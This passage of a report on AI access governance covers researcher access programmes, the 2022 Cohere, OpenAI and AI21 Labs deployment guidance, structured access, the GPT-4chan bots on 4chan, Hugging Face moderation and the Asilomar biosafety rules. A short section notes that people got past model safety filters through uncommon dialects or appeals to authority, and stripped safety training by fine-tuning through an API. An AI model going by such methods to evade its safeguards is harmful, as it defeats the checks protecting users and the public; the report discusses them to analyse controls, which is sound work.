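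Researchers who want access to closed models mostly apply to the developer or to a university or public scheme. On September 19, 2026, Lavinda's *After the Award* examined ten programmes open to academics. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, universities or a group of institutions ran three, and the last was a US government pilot that allocates computing time. Six programmes granted credits (which pay for a limited amount of use), two granted user accounts, one granted computing time, and one granted a mixture. Credits make research cheaper, but they do not by themselves give a researcher the weights or the training data.

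These programmes resemble the middle ring that Liang and colleagues described, but they have no shared board to advise on applications. Lavinda found that nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven did not report how researchers had used it. Liang and colleagues wanted developers to treat release as a continuing responsibility, and researchers have little to plan with when a programme's page leaves out the duration of access.

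A researcher may also need an employer's approval. Lavinda won a workspace with 25 accounts from an AI company, but her university required a review even for free AI tools. She submitted a request and got an automatic ticket number. After 18 days, nobody had given her a decision or told her who would make one. The Stanford procedure did not cover this obstacle, and allowed research to begin once the developer had granted access. A single case cannot show how common such delays are.

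Specialists who test models for dangerous abilities face tighter limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they typically get restricted access, little technical information and not enough time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not make clear what that means in practice. More access could help testers miss fewer dangers, but it would expose companies to some risk of leaks and create more work for their staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that independent researchers lack companies' records of conversations and safety incidents, so they often cannot see how a model fails in ordinary use.

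Developers still choose the members of each ring. In November 2026, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported. There is good reason to restrict such a model, since attackers could use it as well as defenders. But the same company builds the model, assesses the danger and decides whom to trust, an arrangement Liang and colleagues objected to in 2022.

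Access also does not make a researcher independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record that the Kenyan team ran the models itself. In the African projects, researchers who designed their own tests but relied on someone else's computers or model access achieved at most partial independence. The study could include only projects with enough public documentation, so its cases may not be typical.

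Their definition requires that independent evaluators be able to choose their methods, repeat their tests, continue their work over time and publish without undue influence from the developer. The Stanford board could have helped a researcher get access for one project, but she would have needed a new call for proposals and the developer's approval again to repeat the tests on its next model.

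## The 2022 joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs

The Stanford group's proposal did not cover products. Sixteen days after it was published, on June 2, 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, released joint guidance on deploying them, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022).

OpenAI was the best known of the three. Cohere, a start-up in Toronto, trained and hosted its own models and had raised more than $170 million by July 2022, according to Tech Brew's *How three startups working with large language models are thinking about ethics* (2022). AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, sold access to its models through AI21 Studio. All three companies kept their model weights private and let customers build products on the models through an API. In March, OpenAI had said it was discussing safety and misuse with other companies in the same business.

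### Shevlane's case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defended this way of working in detail. The Partnership on AI and others had mostly asked what information researchers should publish or withhold. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought developers should instead ask how to structure access to the technology.

A model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool. Shevlane argued that withholding some of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones, because people then know either too little to use the tool at all or enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

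With an API, customers can use the tool without holding the information. Shevlane described two kinds of control this gives a developer. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing those limits by retraining the model or building a copy.

A developer can restrict how its model is used without changing the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool, instead of trying to remove medicine from the training data. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

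Suppose OpenAI approves a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The customer's program puts each question after a few sample exchanges, in which the chatbot answers questions about mathematics and declines one about politics. GPT-3 will probably continue the pattern. If the customer later removes the samples to make a general chatbot, OpenAI can notice the change in the text it receives and close the account.

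A developer that discovers a harmful use can also withdraw the model or narrow what it does. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connected this ability to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people understand a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them.

The main drawback is for researchers, who cannot freely inspect or change the model. Shevlane pointed out that they had already used the API to study GPT-3's truthfulness and biases. Developers could also offer fine-tuning, snapshots from earlier in training, and logins with deeper access, but they have to be willing to do so. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less.

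The controls can also fail. A customer can train an imitation of a model on its answers, although quotas slow this down. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites experiments in which people got past a model's safety filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. In others, researchers removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through an API, which is a problem for Shevlane's suggestion that developers let outsiders modify models under supervision. An API also cannot stop someone from downloading a similar model elsewhere. In June 2022 the open alternatives to GPT-3 were much smaller, so this mattered less than it would later.

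Shevlane also responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Like Liang and colleagues, he argued that giving everyone access to a model does not give anyone a say in how others use it. He added that some tools mainly help people who already have power. For instance, an employee cannot install workplace surveillance software to watch the boss. Shevlane proposed letting governments or a neutral third party decide who gets access to what, but neither was doing so for the three companies in 2022. His argument therefore supports providing access through an API more strongly than letting the seller write all the rules.

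### Seven practices

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs grouped their recommendations under three headings. Under "Prohibit misuse", they asked providers to publish rules against material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The rules should name areas that need extra scrutiny and ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should also build systems to enforce the rules. These "may include" limits on the number of requests, content filters, approval of customers' applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity.

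The second heading, "Mitigate unintentional harm", covers faults that appear without bad intent. Providers should evaluate a model comprehensively, reduce bias in its training text, and use human feedback to make unsafe answers less common. Because some faults will remain, they should document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and give safety advice for particular uses.

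Under "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", the companies recommended building diverse teams, seeking input from many kinds of people, and publishing lessons about safety and misuse. They also asked providers to treat everyone who works on a model with respect, including people who review and label its answers, and to hold contractors to clear standards, such as letting labellers opt out of a task.

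In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to generate long, misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were a bigger danger. Other companies could learn from this without repeating the study.

The practices differ in how far an outsider could check them, and in how well they work once a developer has published a model's weights:

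| Practice | What an outsider could check | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish usage rules | Whether they exist and what they forbid | Can continue as licence terms, with uncertain legal force |
| Enforce the rules | Some limits and filters, but not how many violators the company catches | The developer loses most of its means of enforcement |
| Evaluate the model and reduce harmful behaviour | The model's answers, but usually not its training data | Has to happen before release, and users can undo it |
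| Document weaknesses | Whether obvious faults are missing, but not what the company knew | Continues, and outsiders can test the model more thoroughly |
| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | Little, unless the company publishes details | Continues |
| Publish lessons | What the company published, but not what it left out | Continues, but the developer sees less of how people use the model |
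| Treat workers with respect | Little, unless the company or its workers disclose conditions | Continues |

Only the first practice is easy to check in full. Researchers can probe a company's filters, but doing so may break its rules. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policies. Developers could disclose what they pay data workers, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asks whether they do.

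The three companies recommended comprehensive evaluation but did not specify any tests or say what results should delay a launch. For example, a provider that found one in twenty of its model's medical answers to be dangerous could describe the problem in its documentation, advise customers to be careful and launch the model the same day without clearly breaking any of the recommendations.

The joint recommendations also set no deadlines, required no reports on compliance, and named no auditor or penalty, so they were not binding on the companies. The usage rules were binding on customers, because a company could close the account of anyone who broke its terms. Klyman argues that such usage policies shift responsibility for harm from developers to users, who are sometimes badly placed to bear it. One example is a person in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm.

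Application approval was only one of the joint statement's suggestions for enforcement, so companies with very different practices could follow it. In June 2022 OpenAI still required approval before a customer's application went live. AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines* let customers who follow the rules serve live users "without any additional approval", though the company can suspend them later.

### Whether the practices work for open models

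The three companies based the principles on selling API access but hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including for models that a developer published openly or used only internally. Most of the practices apply to an open model in some form, except enforcement, which Shevlane treats as the main advantage of an API.

If a customer uses an API to write 50,000 fake product reviews in an afternoon, the provider can notice the many similar requests and close the account. But if the same person runs downloaded weights on a private computer, the developer can rely only on its licence and, like BigScience, has difficulty detecting breaches.

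A company that hosts an open model for others could do some of this work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predicted that most people would use hosted versions even for open models, because running a model takes hardware and expertise. They wanted hosts to report on misuse. But Klyman found little evidence that hosts enforced developers' policies. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered models from Cohere, AI21 Labs and several other developers, and would have needed to apply different rules to each developer's models.

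Even a provider that does not release its models openly can have trouble monitoring its users. In *Senate AI Insight Forum*, its 2023 written submission to a US Senate forum, Cohere advertised that customers could run its models in several companies' clouds or on their own premises. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want this, but it presumably gives Cohere less opportunity to monitor them.

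### Support and criticism

OpenAI published the statement with comments from five supporters, none of whom promised to adopt its practices. Anthropic wrote that language models had "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step. Google stressed the analysis of models and training data. Microsoft wanted the industry to share best practices and work with academics, civil society and governments. John Bansemer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomed efforts to show users where they needed to take extra care.

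Percy Liang, the fifth supporter, commended the companies for taking a first step but thought academia, industry and civil society needed a larger part in developing more detailed norms. He wrote that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result, repeating the argument behind Stanford's proposed review board. The statement illustrated this concern, because three sellers had written recommendations about their own product and named no customers, data workers or members of the public who had helped. They did invite other organisations to contact them about taking part.

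The day after the announcement, VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* described the recommendations as rather abstract, with no real way to enforce them even against the signatories. It also questioned whether companies would manage to collaborate as the statement recommended, citing Google's dismissal of the former heads of its AI ethics team.

VentureBeat suggested that the companies might be practising "soft compliance" ahead of the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. This is plausible but hard to establish, because OpenAI had restricted GPT-3's uses since at least early 2021 and had commercial reasons to keep spam and abuse off its service regardless of EU regulation. Both motives may have played a part.

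### No joint update, and three separate sets of rules

The companies expected their recommendations to change significantly and promised to update them together with the wider community. They later revised their own policies but appear not to have published a later version of the joint recommendations, and OpenAI's website still has the June 2022 text.

OpenAI soon dropped one of the measures it had suggested. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from October 25, 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application for review. Two weeks later the company stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Monitoring can catch a customer who changes an application after approval, but it finds harm only once people are using the product. The changelog does not show whether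 violations rose or fell.

The three companies' rules had diverged by April 2024, according to Klyman's comparison of 30 developers. Cohere and OpenAI each explicitly banned 46 kinds of use, compared with an average of 20 among developers that kept their weights private. AI21 Labs barred customers from automatically posting its models' text where more than 100 people might see it. Cohere also restricted automated posting, but OpenAI had no explicit rule on it. Unlike AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI explicitly banned political uses such as campaigning. Klyman counted only explicit wording, so a general ban on illegal or harmful uses might cover some of the gaps.

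Klyman cites the joint statement as a sign that norms on use restrictions were emerging. By 2024, policies restricting use were common, although their content varied and some developers had none. The statement may have encouraged developers to adopt them, but companies also had legal and commercial reasons to restrict their customers, and OpenAI had published rules before it signed.

OpenAI's policy of November 2026 still reflects much of the statement's first heading. The company bans spam and fraud, and forbids customers to classify people by personal traits or to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and employment without human review. It still requires prior approval for a few uses, including national security work and services that resell access to its models. Its rules on military work have changed more. According to Klyman, it reportedly deleted a ban on "military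 and warfare" uses in January 2024, and it now supports some national security uses under conditions it sets.

OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models' answers to train competing models. It argues that a copy could gain the abilities of the original without its safeguards. Shevlane gives the same reason for controlling reproduction. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. Another rule bans "unsolicited safety testing", so outsiders may need OpenAI's permission to check its safeguards.

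Cohere's *Usage Policy*, last updated in November 2024, similarly encourages safety research but requires specific authorisation for tests that would break its rules, apart from security research covered by a separate policy. Cohere can suspend customers who break the rules, and customers must impose similar requirements on their own users. Operators of public chatbots that run on Cohere's models must tell people that they are talking to a machine.

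The companies' record on evaluation and disclosure is mixed. In July 2022 Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Tech Brew that the company screened training data for hate speech and consulted a group of expert advisers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 assessment of companies' promises to the US government, gave Cohere credit for publishing test results on toxicity and bias, but none for adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

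The public also learned little about enforcement. In March 2022 OpenAI was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. While the AI Act was still a draft, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots for forbidden purposes, or whether companies did anything about it. They thought a company could estimate the figures cheaply if software sorted a small sample of conversations and people checked the difficult ones. In 2024 Klyman still found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies.

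All three companies eventually published the weights of some models, giving up much of the control they had through an API. Cohere did so through its research arm, Cohere Labs, whose policy forbids harassment, fraud and several other uses, as well as generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. AI21 Labs released its Jamba models under the *Jamba Open Model License Agreement*, which requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Anyone who distributes a model built with Jamba must also put "Jamba" at the start of its name, which makes the model's origin easier to trace but does not reveal how people use it. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

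## GPT-4chan: public condemnation in place of a rule

On June 3, 2022, the day after Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published their guidance, the Swiss machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher posted a YouTube video about a language model he called the worst AI ever. He had trained it to imitate the users of a hate-filled message board, then let it post there as if it were one of them. Many AI researchers thought he had behaved badly, but they had no agreed rule to judge him by and no body to enforce one.

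### The model and the bots

4chan is an anonymous message board whose "politically incorrect" section, /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism and misogyny. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three million threads from /pol/, which other researchers had already released as a dataset. EleutherAI had published GPT-J because it believed safety researchers needed open models. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), the project took about three months, and Kilcher at first planned a paper on how 4chan users reacted to the model. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) quotes a graduate student, Kathryn Cramer, who pointed out that OpenAI's controls would have stopped Kilcher from building such a bot on GPT-3.

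Nine copies of the bot wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of everything posted on /pol/ that day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day. In total, they wrote over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*.

The bots did not identify themselves as bots. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, describes how users tried to work out who the new poster was. Some suspected a government agent or a team. Blank posts eventually gave the bots away. The model had learned from people who posted only a picture, but it could not post pictures itself, so its imitations were blank. After Kilcher shut the bots down, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

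Kilcher put the model's weights on Hugging Face, published code for running it on a server, and opened a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the program that did the posting. In the model's documentation, he warned that it would probably produce hate speech, and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits on scope, impact and duration.

### How Hugging Face closed access

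Hugging Face's 2021 terms let it remove anything it had a concern about. But it had no content policy for a case like this and no moderation department like those at social media companies (Gorwa and Veale, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023). Kilcher had contacted the company before uploading the model. Lewis Tunstall, an employee, later said that a feature for restricting access had not been ready and that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

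Critics posted on the model's page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan and test it, but asked why Kilcher had let it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, wanted access to the model restricted. She wrote that medical researchers often share sensitive data only with people who register, describe their study and sign an agreement. One medical dataset also requires a course in research ethics. Her suggestion resembled the application process the Stanford group had proposed the month before, except that she wanted the hosting site to run it.

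Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of running the bots. After much internal debate, though, it had decided to leave the model up because Kilcher had given clear warnings and the company had disabled the feature that let visitors try it. Delangue thought researchers could use the model to learn about places like 4chan, whose text is already in the training data of other models.

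Several commenters thought Hugging Face had dealt with the smaller danger. A visitor using the text box gets one answer at a time, whereas someone with the weights can generate and post text automatically, as Kilcher had. They asked the company to block the model until it could restrict access properly. On June 7 the company rushed out a feature for restricting access and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times.

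| Step | What visitors could no longer do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the trial box | Try the model on its Hugging Face page | Download it, or use Kilcher's website |
| Restrict access | Download it without asking | Request access, although one user reported that the download then failed |
| Disable access | Download it from Hugging Face | Use an existing copy, or find one elsewhere |

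Hugging Face calls the restricted-access feature "gating". The model's page stays public, but visitors have to request access to the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the current version, in which visitors must share their username and email address with the model's author. The author can also ask for more information and require visitors to accept a licence before downloading.

Gating is off unless the author turns it on, but Hugging Face imposed it on GPT-4chan. Even with gating, the author chooses who gets access, which does little to reassure people who distrust the author's judgement, as many of Kilcher's critics did.

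Disabling access also had a limit, because users shared copies of the model elsewhere. On the page where critics were asking for its removal, one user linked to a copy, with the weights on the Internet Archive and the remaining files on GitHub. Others shared copies through Reddit, Twitter and Kilcher's chat server.

### What Liang and Reich asked researchers to sign

On June 21, two weeks after Hugging Face acted, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They admitted that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying foundation models responsibly, but argued that its members should still condemn clearly irresponsible practices.

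Liang and Reich distinguished between training the model and deploying it. They could imagine a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it online, but saw no reasonable case for posting tens of thousands of hateful messages on the board under false pretences. People had linked the board to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure".

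By July 5 the statement had 360 signatories, from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. They included Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive; Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research laboratory; and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. Their companies had very different policies on publishing weights, but they didn't have to agree on one to sign. Liang and Reich condemned the bots without saying whether Kilcher should have kept the weights private or whether Hugging Face had been right to block them. The statement therefore gave developers little guidance on how to release a risky model, beyond not using it to run undisclosed hate-speech bots.

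In a June 2022 newsletter, Brookings, a Washington research institute, called the three companies' guidance "far from binding" and said Kilcher had obviously ignored it. This is a little harsh, since the guidance was for companies that provide language models and came out only a day before his video, when the bots had already finished posting.

### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm, and he doubted that more bots and foul language had hurt anyone on /pol/, where users expected both. He also challenged Oakden-Rayner to name any harm people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words, all freely available.

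Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied in Vice to the first argument, saying that people need not wait for such easily foreseen harm to happen before objecting. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had reinforced the board's opinions and might have pushed someone over the edge. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared the effect to passive smoking, where each exposure does too little damage to trace.

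If Rogers is right, nobody could have produced the evidence Kilcher asked for, even if the harm was real. Readers of an anonymous board cannot tell which model wrote a post, and nobody followed up with them afterwards. Without that evidence, his critics could not say how large the harm was either, though some wrote as if they knew.

The second argument is about marginal risk, the test that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to policymakers a year later. It has some force because GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were both public, and a skilled person could have combined them. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that Kilcher had made this much easier for people with less skill by explaining the method, publishing a model already tuned to produce abuse, and supplying code to run it. Only the posting program was left to write. Kilcher said that program was the real obstacle, since most websites require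 logins and even 4chan had blocked him. He also found the model hard to aim at a particular target. These difficulties make a large harassment campaign less likely, but a harasser could still paste in the model's text by hand, without a posting program.

Kilcher also claimed, as a scientific result, that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Delangue cited this as one reason for leaving the model up. Kurenkov objected that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a model could improve its score just by losing what it had learned in training and answering more randomly. In a later remake, *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs trained a newer model on threads from the same board, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The base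 model was different, so this is not an exact repeat of Kilcher's experiment, but it counts against his claim.

### Whether a mass letter was fair

Some researchers objected to both the bots and the letter. Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but thought that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported. He thought there must be more civil and practical ways to respond.

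Tran had a point about procedure. Liang and Reich acknowledged that the field had no norms, then asked hundreds of people, many employed by its richest companies, to censure one man for breaking with responsible practice. Kilcher had no hearing and nobody to appeal to. But a norm is hard to establish if people wait for a written rule before objecting, and deceiving strangers with a hate-speech bot was clearly irresponsible. Kilcher also had some means of defending himself, as he had a large YouTube audience and was chief technology officer of a company, DeepJudge.

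Oakden-Rayner, one of Kilcher's critics, received transphobic and other hateful messages after their exchange. Kilcher condemned the messages. Anyone thinking of publicly criticising the next such project could see that they might face similar abuse.

The letter probably damaged Kilcher's reputation among researchers, but any other effect is hard to find. Liang and Reich did not ask an employer, funder or conference to act, and the model was already offline when they wrote. Kilcher's audience seems to have liked the video, which had 143,000 views by mid-June and was his fifth most watched. The letter did not shut him out of research either. His Hugging Face profile lists a paper from 2023 and membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot.

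Hugging Face had more practical power with far fewer people, because it could cut off the most convenient source of the model within days without Kilcher's agreement. But it relied on its general right to remove content, and it had changed its mind under public pressure, so another uploader could not have predicted what it would allow.

### Hosting sites as enforcers since 2022

In August 2022, Hugging Face published a content policy with clear guidelines for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, the policy only invited public feedback and didn't say what standards they had to meet. The company replaced the policy in June 2023 with a single list of restricted content for everything on the site. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how models represent people. Staff would consider where a model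 came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Hugging Face's current policy, dated April 2025, restricts "Content promoting discrimination or hate speech", according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The company can remove or disable content and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain about its decisions. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps before uploading a model to reduce the risk that people could use it to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, but this requirement does not mention hate speech.

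The wording does not settle what would happen to GPT-4chan today, because a model that can write hate speech does not necessarily promote it. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a hosting site could judge, which are what the developer intended, how people have used the model, and how they might use it. Kilcher could call his purpose research or a prank, but his own use of the model to run bots would count heavily against him. Possible use is the hardest to assess, since almost any capable language model could produce abuse after some fine-tuning.

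Hugging Face hosts successors to GPT-4chan. Yotsuba, the remake by frzr-labs, is gated, and its developers say they give the weights only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams. The licence forbids posting the model's output in public or sending it to anyone who has not consented, which would rule out what Kilcher did. Yet visitors to the developers' website are also invited to try the model there. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, another developer, v2ray, offers two models trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/ and only asks users to check the output before putting it online.

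Hugging Face's staff cannot debate every model as they did GPT-4chan, because the site hosts over two million, according to *Hugging Face* by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The site relies partly on users to report problems, and a report about a model opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This favours cases that attract attention. Decisions can also be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company removed models that made China's president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

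Other hosts set different limits. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, a policy of the software-sharing site GitHub, bans AI projects designed for sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it.

These differences matter because users can move a model from one site to another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them elsewhere. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had moved to Hugging Face.

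## Asilomar, biosafety committees and the bird flu papers: review in biology

When Percy Liang and Rob Reich condemned Kilcher's bots, they had no rule to cite or committee to send the case to. Biologists were in a similar position in 1974, when a few laboratories had learned to combine the DNA of different species and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Two years later, US researchers with federal grants had to follow detailed safety rules. People who want shared rules for AI often cite this history, and in 2017 a group of AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had also met, to write principles for their own field.

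### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They often insert it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides. They commonly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape the laboratory inside a worker and spread a toxin gene or a cancer-causing viral gene.

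In July 1974, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The committee had no power to enforce this, but researchers appear to have complied. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

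About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. They agreed that most of the research should resume if scientists planned containment as part of each experiment and matched it to the estimated risk. Physical containment meant equipment and buildings that kept organisms in. Biological containment meant using bacteria and carrier DNA that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. The participants described four levels:

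| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | Inserting random pieces of mammal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, filters, air pressure that draws air inward, weakened bacteria |
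| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The Asilomar participants thought scientists should not yet attempt some experiments at all, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The participants admitted they were largely guessing. They knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They therefore proposed starting with strict precautions, researching the unknowns, and meeting regularly to revise the precautions. They also agreed that anyone who developed safer bacteria would share them freely with other laboratories.

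### How a scientists' agreement became binding

The Asilomar participants asked individual scientists to use the conference's proposals as a guide until governments wrote codes of practice. A scientist who ignored the proposals risked colleagues' disapproval but no formal penalty.

In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on the conference's approach and made compliance a condition of its grants for this research. Bloomfield points out in *The Republic of Science Grants* that Congress had not told NIH to regulate laboratory safety. NIH could do so because researchers needed its money. In 2024 its budget was $48 billion, more than 80% of it for grants.

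NIH left most of the work to institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments at the institutions where they take place. Under the guidelines as they stood in 2026, a university researcher who wants to alter a virus goes through these steps:

1. She describes the experiment and her proposed precautions to her university's committee, which includes people from outside the university.
2. The committee checks the risk and the containment. It can approve the work, require changes or refuse.
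3. For a few of the most dangerous experiments, such as making a virus resistant to a drug, she also needs approval from NIH.
4. If something goes seriously wrong, the university must tell NIH within 30 days, or immediately after some kinds of exposure. NIH (2026) notes that anyone can request these reports under freedom of information law.
5. If she or the university breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding, including money for other recombinant DNA research there.

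The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national body, advised NIH on the guidelines and discussed difficult cases in public. In 2019, NIH replaced it with a committee that covered emerging biotechnology more broadly.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad bone marrow cells that he had treated with recombinant DNA. He lost federal grants because he did not have the approvals he needed, and no one had to prove that he had harmed the patients. Kilcher's critics had no broken rule to point to when he asked them for evidence of harm.

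Bloomfield argues that scientists accepted NIH's power because other scientists ran the agency and left most enforcement to the universities. This gave NIH expert advice and cheap supervision, but Bloomfield thinks NIH is weak at enforcing its own rules and at noticing when researchers have too much freedom. A biosafety committee may hesitate to stop a project that brings its university money and prestige.

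NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. No serious accident had occurred. As with GPT-2, this could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. But biologists had stronger reasons for relaxing the rules than the absence of an accident, because they had tested some of their fears directly. For example, they had checked whether weakened bacteria survived and whether viral DNA inside bacteria could infect animals.

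### Private laboratories

The guidelines were a condition of grants, so they did not bind laboratories that needed no grant. Genentech, which opened in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant DNA, used private investors' money. Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to companies but passed none. NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme, and many took part. Following a respected standard could reassure investors, insurers and neighbours.

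After a dispute over a planned laboratory for recombinant DNA research at Harvard, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study whether to allow the research. The panel recommended allowing it with extra precautions. In 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, a local law that applied to companies as well as universities.

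According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), US oversight is a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, and there is still no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, including in private laboratories.

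In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its guidelines, first issued fifty years earlier, with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would apply the rules to every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if a company or charity paid for that project. Institutions without NIH money could still stay outside the rules, and the agency asked only how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

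### Who decided what the problem was

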